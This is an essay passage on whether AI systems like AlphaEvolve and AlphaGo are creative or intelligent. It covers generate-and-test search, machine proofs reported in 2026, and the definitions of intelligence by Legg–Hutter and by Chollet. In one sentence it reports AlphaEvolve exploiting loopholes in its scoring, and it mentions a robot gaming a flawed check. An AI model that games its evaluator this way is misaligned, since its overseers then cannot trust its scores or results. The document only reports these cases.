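There are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, ways to put one queen in each row, and 92 of them solve the puzzle. Someone who guessed at random and learned only whether each guess was right would need about 182,000 guesses on average. Following the four steps takes far fewer. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that about 14% of random starts lead to a solution, after four changes on average, and that the others get stuck after about three. The program therefore needs roughly seven starts and 22 changes. It checks 56 arrangements for each change, or about 1,200 in total.

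No part of this program contains a solution or a strategy for finding one. It works because counting attacks is much easier than solving the puzzle, and because the count shows partial progress. The check must also be correct. If the programmer forgot that queens attack along diagonals, the program would soon return a worthless arrangement with a perfect score, much as the robot ended up walking on its elbows.

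A little knowledge in the generator helps even more. Two queens can't share a column, so a generator that uses this fact guesses only arrangements with one queen in each row and column. There are 8! = 40,320 of these, including all 92 solutions, so random guessing now takes about 438 tries. That one observation cuts the number of tries by a factor of more than 400. The number of candidates a system has to try is therefore a rough sign of how much knowledge went into proposing them. We can't infer much about intelligence from a new and valuable result until we know how many failures came before it and who supplied the check.

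### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models as the generator. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from its database, puts them in a prompt with their scores, and has a language model propose changes. The evaluator scores the new program, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database, and the cycle repeats. For most of the mathematical problems, each program is itself a search method that has a fixed time to find the best solution it can. One call to a language model, which takes a lot of computation, can then start a search that goes through millions of candidates with little computation.

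The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that computers perform constantly. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 grids takes 64 multiplications, and a method based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve developed a program that found a way to do it in 48 for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other methods also use fewer than 49, but those cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger grids, as Strassen's can. They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), also reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

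These results refute Lovelace's objection if it is meant to cover all machines. Novikov and colleagues say that a person defines the "what" and AlphaEvolve works out the "how", but Lovelace thought people had to supply the "how". Nobody knew how to order a machine to multiply those grids in 48 steps, only how to check that it had been done.

Others have since built similar systems. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. A year after first announcing AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that the system had improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, a classic problem in combinatorics, and had suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. In July 2026 the company made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. They still provide a baseline algorithm and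 the goals, as Beyer (2026) explains in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

The language model's proposals are far from blind. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, used millions of proposals from small models and gained nothing from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and improves with better models. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared cheap and expensive models while applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. On a fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it still beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because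 the cheap ones added variety. Both knowledge and chance seem to contribute, in proportions that depend on the problem.

Much of the work behind a high score can also be routine. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems, not including AlphaEvolve itself, and classified every change to the code. The most common change was adjusting numerical settings. Changes to an algorithm's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. The researchers then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their settings using a standard statistical method limited to 24 tries. In 13 of 15 cases, this equaled or beat the best score of the entire run. Much of the later "evolution" in these runs was therefore tuning that needed no language model. But the tuning had to start from an existing program,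 and the language model did the inventive part of producing it.

People do more than supply the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours, but they found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by an expert on the problem. In one test, they asked it for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that meet a condition involving lines. It fell well short of the best known result. When they told it only that a better result was possible, it improved at once and eventually matched the known one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their scoring, so the evaluator needs careful design, as it does in digital evolution.

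"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs deep new insights. Terence Tao, a coauthor, later described what current AI offers as "artificial general cleverness". The paper's conclusion concerns one system in 2025, and the machine proofs of 2026 came from other methods. Requiring deep new insights is also a high standard for originality, since much good human research combines standard ideas too.

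### AlphaGo's move 37

These questions had already come up in March 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators first thought this was a mistake, because Go tradition strongly disfavored such a placement so early. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move.

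A player has about 250 legal moves to choose from in a typical Go position, far too many for the kind of search that the chess computer Deep Blue relied on. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe three parts that made the search manageable:

- The policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong human players.
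- The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games that the program had played against itself.
- The tree search tries out sequences of moves. At each step it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers, the average result of that move so far and a bonus for exploring it.

The bonus is proportional to P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of trials from that position and n is the number of those trials that used the move. Suppose that P is 1 in 10,000 and the search has not yet tried the move. After 10,000 trials, the formula gives 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, and after a million it gives 0.1. By then, the formula gives less than 0.001 for a move with a P of one half that has been tried 900,000 times. A long search therefore eventually tries moves that people hardly ever play, and if the value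 network rates the resulting positions highly, the search keeps returning to them.

This seems to be how AlphaGo arrived at move 37. David Silver, who led the project, reported that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated human games would almost never have chosen it, so AlphaGo was not just copying its training data. Its search was extensive but not brute force, as a contributor to *What was so great about Move 37*, an online discussion, points out, because the networks steered it away from nearly all of the possible continuations.

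Lee won the fourth game after a move that the policy network had also given a probability of about 1 in 10,000. People called the move a stroke of genius. Both moves were rare, surprising and strong, so if move 37 is less creative than Lee's, the reason must be how the two players found them.

### Insight and creativity

In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards of comparative psychology, the field that studies animal minds. Researchers in that field distinguish an animal that stumbles on a solution by trial and error from one that works it out before acting. One sign that an animal has worked it out is mental scenario building, or trying out possible actions in the mind. Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of scenario building, so AlphaGo has one important part of creative problem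 solving. It lacks others, above all the ability to apply its methods across different domains.

One advantage of this approach is that psychologists developed the standard for crows and apes, not to include or exclude machines. AlphaGo's programmers gave it the exact rules of Go, while a crow has to learn how sticks and hooks behave, so one might object that AlphaGo's scenarios came too easily. That objection doesn't apply to DeepMind's later program MuZero, which learned its own model of how a game unfolds and played Go at least as well. AlphaGo's narrowness is a harder objection to answer, because AlphaGo could plan only in Go, while ravens and apes can plan with tools in situations that their ancestors never met.

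The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished three ways of reaching them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves and allows ideas that nobody could have had before. Her example is the chemist August Kekulé. Chemists were used to thinking of open chains of carbon atoms, but he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring.

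By this account, AlphaEvolve's combinations of standard techniques are combinational and exploratory. Whether Move 37 was exploratory or transformational depends on which rules we count. It did not change the rules of Go, but it helped overturn human players' unwritten rules about where to place stones. Boden's definition also allows a process without understanding to produce creative ideas, because it requires only that an idea be new, surprising and valuable. Anyone who thinks such creativity requires a mind would have to argue that novelty, surprise or value does.

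### Originality as a test of intelligence

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought that programs could pass Turing's test by trickery, so in 2001 they proposed the Lovelace Test, which uses originality as the bar instead. A machine passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain from its structure, stored knowledge and basic functions, even with time to study them. The result must not come from a hardware fault, and the machine must be able to produce such results repeatedly.

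The result of the test depends on what counts as an explanation. DeepMind's engineers can explain move 37 in general terms, as the outcome of two networks and a search. If that is enough, no machine that people understand in outline can pass. If the engineers must also say why these particular millions of weights favored that point on the board, they probably can't, but then nearly every large neural network passes, including one that produces nonsense. The test measures how well the designers understand the machine, not what the machine can do. We don't apply it to people either. A symphony would be no less original if neuroscientists could explain exactly how the composer's brain produced it.

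Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test avoids this because its score doesn't depend on the process. *Rewriting the Rules of Turing's Imitation Game* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) describes how a judge asks a computer to create something that meets certain criteria, such as a drawing of a poodle climbing the Empire State Building. Each time the computer succeeds, the judge sets harder criteria, and the computer's score is the number of rounds it passes. Image generators now draw the poodle in seconds, so the test needs harder requests than it did in 2015, which its design allows. A more serious problem is that the test measures whether a machine can satisfy unusual requests, so a dull story that meets every criterion scores as well as a good one. The judge also supplies much of the originality by inventing the criteria. Riedl thinks it is futile to pick a score above which something counts as intelligent.

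### Is human discovery any different?

Perhaps people also discover things by variation and selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought consists of blind variation and selective retention, in which thinkers go through many possible ideas, mostly without noticing, and keep the few that fit. He reasoned that any real gain in knowledge has to begin with a step whose success nobody could foresee, because otherwise the knowledge would already exist. If Campbell is right, we can't dismiss AlphaEvolve or AlphaGo merely because they generate and test possibilities.

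Pothos and Widdows contrast the sudden realization behind many human innovations with the gradual trial and error by which other animals seem to reach all of theirs. Their examples of sudden realization are benzene and penicillin. But penicillin fits Campbell's account better, because a mold got into one of Alexander Fleming's dishes by accident, and Fleming's contribution was to notice that it had killed the bacteria around it. A person who suddenly sees the answer may also have tried and rejected many others first without being aware of it.

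Even so, the variations people try are rarely blind in the way mutations are. When Turing compared educating a machine to evolution, he wrote that an experimenter is not restricted to random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will improve it. A chemist who knows why a compound failed can use that knowledge to choose the next one. Similarly, noticing that queens can't share a column reduced the number of arrangements to try in the eight queens puzzle.

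The remaining difference is one of degree, in how much a searcher learns from its failures. The only information natural selection uses is which variants left more offspring. AlphaGo improved its networks through self-play before the match but learned nothing during it. Evolutionary coding systems keep their earlier programs and scores, but Pelleriti and colleagues found that a median of about 30% of the lines of code they added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. People repeat their mistakes too, but a mathematician who gives up on an argument usually remembers what was wrong with it.

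People also choose their own problems and decide what would count as a solution. AlphaGo's developers specified what counted as a win, and AlphaEvolve's users write the evaluator that scores its solutions. Most human researchers also work on problems set by others, and we don't call them unintelligent for it. But someone has to notice that a question is worth asking before anyone can write a test for its answer, and neither system did that.

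## What do the machine proofs of 2026 show about intelligence?

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that AI was becoming impressive without becoming intelligent. He thought the tools of the time were achieving "artificial general cleverness", but doubted that they could reach anything like genuine artificial general intelligence, by which he meant more than success at many tasks. Over the following year, machines solved several problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. These results are much harder cases for his distinction than those he had when he proposed it.

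### Tao's distinction

Tao defines general cleverness as the ability to "solve broad classes of complex problems via somewhat ad hoc means". He doesn't call this intelligence because the means may be random, rely on brute computation, be fallible, lack any grounding, be impossible to interpret, or resemble tricks in the training data. A clever system can still succeed at more and more tasks, especially when a strict check filters out its mistakes. Tao compares the result to a magic trick, which is less amazing once you know how the magician did it. He thinks that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much less closely linked in AI tools, which developers often optimize for cleverness.

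Some of these reasons would count against people too. Human mathematicians make mistakes, reuse tricks they learned from others, and often can't say where an idea came from. The audience's fading amazement doesn't tell us how good the trick was. The most useful part of the definition is "ad hoc", because mathematicians can examine a finished proof and ask whether its method would help with other problems or only works on this one.

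Tao does not seem to have revised the distinction since. In September 2026 he signed a declaration that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. *Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'* (Bumiller, 2026) quotes him as being "numb to what would have been jaw-dropping events for me a year ago". He has plainly changed his estimate of what machines can do. But he defined cleverness by the methods used, not by what they can achieve, so a proof of a harder theorem does not refute him unless it is also evidence about the methods.

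### What the machines proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that an internal system had settled a question about them that had been open for roughly 90 years. The system proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Scientific American explains that the equations "blow up" at a singularity, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point, which cannot happen in a real fluid.

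*Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) specifies that OpenAI's result is for the equations with forcing, where an outside force acts on the fluid. The result counts as a solution because the official statement of the prize problem allows a breakdown under a smooth outside force, but it left open whether a fluid could break down with no outside force. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved in November, with heavy use of AI, that it can.

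The second result, in October, was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The task is to find whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, and the hypothesis was that, for some number *c* greater than 1, no method can beat *c*ⁿ steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布*, reports that two researchers proposed this in 1999 and that hundreds of papers later assumed it.

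OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations almost simultaneously. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time eventually falls below *c*ⁿ for every *c* greater than 1. The method also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a harder problem. It does not show that 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, and the P versus NP question is still open.

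Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the zeros of this function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ of the numbers up to 10²⁰ are prime, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is within about 2 × 10¹⁰ of the true count.

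Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement to make sure it matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

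Nobody needs to doubt these theorems to doubt that a machine was intelligent in finding them. Three questions remain, and people often run them together:

- Do people understand the proof?
- Did the machine understand it?
- Was the process that found it intelligent?

The answers can vary independently. A lucky search, for example, could find a short proof that every mathematician understands at once.

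### Proofs that people cannot follow

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid deductions that a mechanical procedure can check without understanding. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to other experts, connect with what they already know and use to make progress. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a genuine proof is both, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is so far an answer but not a solution. They compare it to "42", the computer's answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

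They acknowledge that the opposite failure is at least as serious. An argument can convey a grand idea without establishing that the result is true, and other mathematicians then don't know whether they can build on it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records an example from the same day as Alpöge's proof, which consisted of 17 million lines of code that nobody could read. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a readable 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft, so it did not yet prove the hypothesis.

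The readability of a machine-made proof depends largely on how much work people have done on it since. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results of November 20 by how "digested" they are. The most digested proof concerns the Euler equations, a simplified model of fluids without friction. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written it up for human readers. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof is next, because its general strategy is clear but its text still needs work. The Riemann proof is the least digested. AI contributed heavily to all three, so we can learn little from the ranking about how intelligent the AI was.

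A written paper does not always help, either. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof that came with it. The Lean code proves the theorem, but someone who studies the paper learns a different argument.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) explains why this bothers mathematicians like him so much. He argues that mathematics aims mainly at understanding rather than answers. People who lack understanding can't tell which question they need answered, so the answers they ask for may not help them. To understand a new idea deeply, mathematicians have to take it apart and rebuild it for themselves, and until they do, a discovery is "just words on a page". Cohn gained from Maryna Viazovska's solution to a problem he had attempted for years, because it opened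 up lines of work that he could contribute to. He complains that AI's solutions are often cryptic and needlessly complicated.

Other mathematicians have made the same case collectively. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which De Toffoli and Duede mention, asks researchers to follow open-science principles and to affirm that authors are human. In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy fertile ground. Tao (2026) had given an example a few days before OpenAI's announcement. The Navier–Stokes problem has little direct use in weather forecasting, where existing methods already work well. Its value lay in the further mathematics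 it could inspire, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose.

These are serious complaints about what the proofs do for people, but they show very little about the machine. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki, who published a long argument for the abc conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers. Most other mathematicians have been unable to follow it. Cohn supposes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, and says it would then be a magnificent individual achievement even though it has done little for anyone else. Nobody would infer from other mathematicians' confusion that Mochizuki did not understand his own work. Cohn also allows that machines' messy solutions may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas".

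De Toffoli and Duede observe that, in the past, no mathematician could produce a hugely complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. The Fields medalists likewise write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights. People therefore treated famous problems as a proxy test for insight, assuming that they couldn't be solved without it. Now that machines have solved some, either the machines had insights or the test no longer works. We can't tell which from the length and ugliness of the proofs. The medalists seem to lean toward the first possibility when they warn that, without mathematicians to develop them, "AI-conceived ideas would never become fully alive".

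### Did the machine understand its proof?

A valid formal proof is weak evidence that its author understood it, since the programs that checked all 17 million lines did so without understanding them. Claude's work leading up to the proof is better evidence, and Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's long description of it.

Alpöge traces the argument to a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution and whose first several derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated *m* times, there are at most *d*/*m* solutions. For a given *d*, a larger *m* therefore gives a better bound.

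This is difficult to imitate with whole numbers, since numbers have no obvious derivative. By Alpöge's account, he found a toy version of the problem where two ideas combined well, and guided Claude toward a similar situation in the full problem. They then looked at chains of "theta lifts", operations from an advanced part of number theory, each of which could stand in for some of the repeated vanishing. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

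Adapting an idea to a setting where its obvious version fails is a good sign of functional understanding. It is hard to see how a system could propose that chain by matching the wording of earlier proofs. But an example chosen by an enthusiastic collaborator does not show how far Claude's understanding extends. Claude might have seen why this step was needed without understanding the long argument as a whole. To find out, mathematicians could ask Claude which parts of the proof are essential, what would go wrong without a given assumption, and whether the same idea should work on a problem it has not seen.

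### Marcus's objections

Marcus raised several objections within two days of the Riemann proof, mostly about the process that produced it. One was that Alpöge had guided Claude, and he quoted Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who said that Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". This is a strong point about the Riemann proof, and Alpöge's own story of the toy problem supports it. Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together, so we can't credit Claude with all the intelligence behind it.

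Some of the machine proofs of 2026 involved little human guidance, however. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT credits the core algorithm to a Claude model working without human intervention. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system also ran largely by itself. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account that its agents reached their result about 88 hours after the first ones started.

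Even so, a system can do all the work without devising the strategy. Tao (2026) traces Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on forced blow-up to a program by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it takes over, just in time for the next. According to Willison, OpenAI took a similar approach and started only after hearing rumors that others had solved such problems. The 3-SAT result is better evidence of originality. Researchers had spent decades building on the assumption that no such algorithm existed, so the model had no established approach to complete.

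Marcus also argued that the Riemann proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that hundreds of people built over several years. He thinks this explains why AI has done better in mathematics than in medicine or business, where nobody can check answers as reliably. Generate-and-test needs a reliable check, so it is reasonable to ask whether the proof was mostly due to Lean.

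But Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, not that it brings the proof closer. Imagine an argument of 1,000 steps with ten valid options at each. If a checker could identify the right option at each step, a program would need at most 10,000 tries. Lean accepts all ten, which leaves 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel. In 88 hours, they could have used at most about a century of computing time, far too little to find a proof by trying routes at random. The models must have been good at judging which steps were promising.

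A single counterexample is weaker evidence of judgment than the long proofs, whose success depends on many choices that no quick calculation can confirm. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Alpöge and Claude had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when certain systems of polynomials can be reversed. Confirming a counterexample requires calculating a determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Such a counterexample could come from a long search with a good filter and little understanding, although there are far too many possible polynomials to search blindly.

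Marcus is probably right about how far the success extends. Skill at choosing steps in a field with perfect checking may not transfer to fields without it. Yudkowsky drew a far more alarming lesson from the Riemann proof, but he described its reach in similar terms. Mowshowitz quotes his view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of the world that covers, and a proof in number theory can't settle their disagreement.

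Marcus's third objection was that the proof, as far as he had heard, had introduced no new techniques or concepts, and he called its 250,000 pages "hardly elegant". That page count was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted this on the Monday after the release, a day after Marcus wrote, and that the true length is about 60,000 pages. News reports were still repeating the larger figure in December, including Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Even 60,000 pages is hardly elegant, but Alpöge said he had deliberately made the proof long and that most of it was probably unnecessary, so its length is a poor guide to how many ideas it contains.

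Two days was also too soon to say that the proof had no new ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities referred to "the new ideas in this proof" while acknowledging that mathematicians had yet to explain them. Researchers made faster progress in explaining the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they posted simpler proofs within days. They would have had little to simplify if the original had succeeded only through a mass of unrelated special cases, so something in it was compact enough for other people to extract and restate. Even so, the website that hosts Anthropic's version still labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

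Finally, Marcus compared the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which he considers an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize to much else. Buckmaster made the same comparison in September, but to convey how much had changed for mathematicians. The comparison describes the process poorly, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI's October results covered nearly every subfield of mathematics. It works better as a warning about forecasts, since people expected Deep Blue's win to change the world and it didn't.

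### How to tell ideas from search

If "ad hoc" is the important word in Tao's definition, we can show that a system has more than cleverness by finding things in its work that are not ad hoc. A reusable concept would be the clearest sign. Stepanov's trick of counting zeros several times over is an idea because people have used it on many equations that he never considered. Chains of theta lifts will also be an idea if number theorists use them to prove other theorems. Alpöge reports that the method already extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions related to the zeta function. This is encouraging, but the generalized hypothesis is closely related to the original problem. It would be more convincing if a model, without a hint, used a concept from one of its own proofs in a distant field.

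Good conjectures would be another sign of intelligence, but there is less evidence of them. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in August 2026 that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". A machine can easily produce thousands of plausible statements and discard the ones that fail on small numbers. Riemann's conjecture was valuable because other people organized their work around it for more than 160 years, and no quick test can identify statements like that. To judge a system's conjectures, we would need to know how many it proposed for each one that experts found worth pursuing, and whether it could explain why that one mattered.

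*The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) reports that in late October the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences listed asking promising questions and providing key ideas among the human contributions that would remain essential. The claim about questions still looks sound, because people chose every problem discussed here. The claim about key ideas was already doubtful, because Anthropic had published its 3-SAT algorithm four days before Tao's post.

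Explanations that teach experts something would also count. When Buckmaster explained the ideas behind the forced blow-up to Tao over the phone, Tao called it a refreshing change from communicating through AI. Tao could interrupt, and Buckmaster could presumably tell which details to leave out. To explain a proof this well, a machine would have to identify the essential parts of its argument. As a test, a specialist could discuss the proof with the machine and then try a related problem that had previously been too hard for them. Polished prose would not be enough to pass, because the specialist would have to be able to do something new afterward. Failing would show less than passing, because intelligent people can also struggle to make themselves understood, as Mochizuki has.

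## Is intelligence skill, or efficiency in acquiring skill?

A finished proof shows what a system can do, but not how much data and practice its makers needed to get it there. Whether that matters depends on the definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it as success in reaching goals across many environments, however the system acquired that ability. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so by his definition a system that needs thousands of games to reach a standard is less intelligent than one that needs forty. On ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the test Chollet designed to go with his definition, the best score rose from under 1% to 100% between March and November 2026.

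### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is best. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

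The formula adds up how well an agent does in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
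- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Improving an agent's reward by 0.1 in the simpler environment therefore adds about a hundred times as much to its overall score as going from zero to the maximum reward in the more complex one.

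Some weighting like this is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that complexity depends partly on the programming language used to measure it, and that a different language can change which of two agents scores higher.

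The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every step, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down. Two steps of resting earn about 0.05, and climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom and gets a low total. Deep Blue also does badly because it can only play chess, which is fairly complex and so gets little weight. It would rank below an agent that merely keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

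But nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce the same description and which run forever, and no general method can determine that. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing the agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* but found that turning the definition into a practical test was not straightforward.

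Legg and Hutter also leave out how an agent became good. They discuss Block's lookup machine and accept that a table of the best action for every situation would get a high score. They write that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", and argue that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about brain size, but it doesn't address how much training an agent needed. Their formula does reward fast learning during the test, since an agent that is slow to discover the rules misses the early rewards. But an agent whose makers had prepared it for those environments would collect the same rewards without learning anything then.

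### Chollet's argument

Chollet made preparation the central issue in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task through built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score alone shows nothing about intelligence. TechTalks' *Artificial intelligence* gives an example of each. Thousands of developers contributed to the chess program Stockfish and tuned tens of thousands of rules. OpenAI's programs for the video game Dota needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play to reach a professional level, and a slight change to the rules made them much worse. The programs are skilled, but much of the intelligence behind Stockfish belonged to its developers, and the Dota programs needed far more practice than any person could get.

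Chollet therefore compares what a system achieves with what it received. For a single task, the core of his formula is:

GD / (P + E)

GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of a good solution that the system must work out for itself because neither its built-in knowledge nor perfect mastery of the practice examples would supply it. P, for priors, is the share that the system already has at the start. E, for experience, is the useful information that the system receives during practice, also in proportion to the solution's length. The full formula averages this ratio over many tasks and possible courses of practice, giving more weight to the tasks and skill levels that people value more. Chollet measures all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute his measure exactly either.

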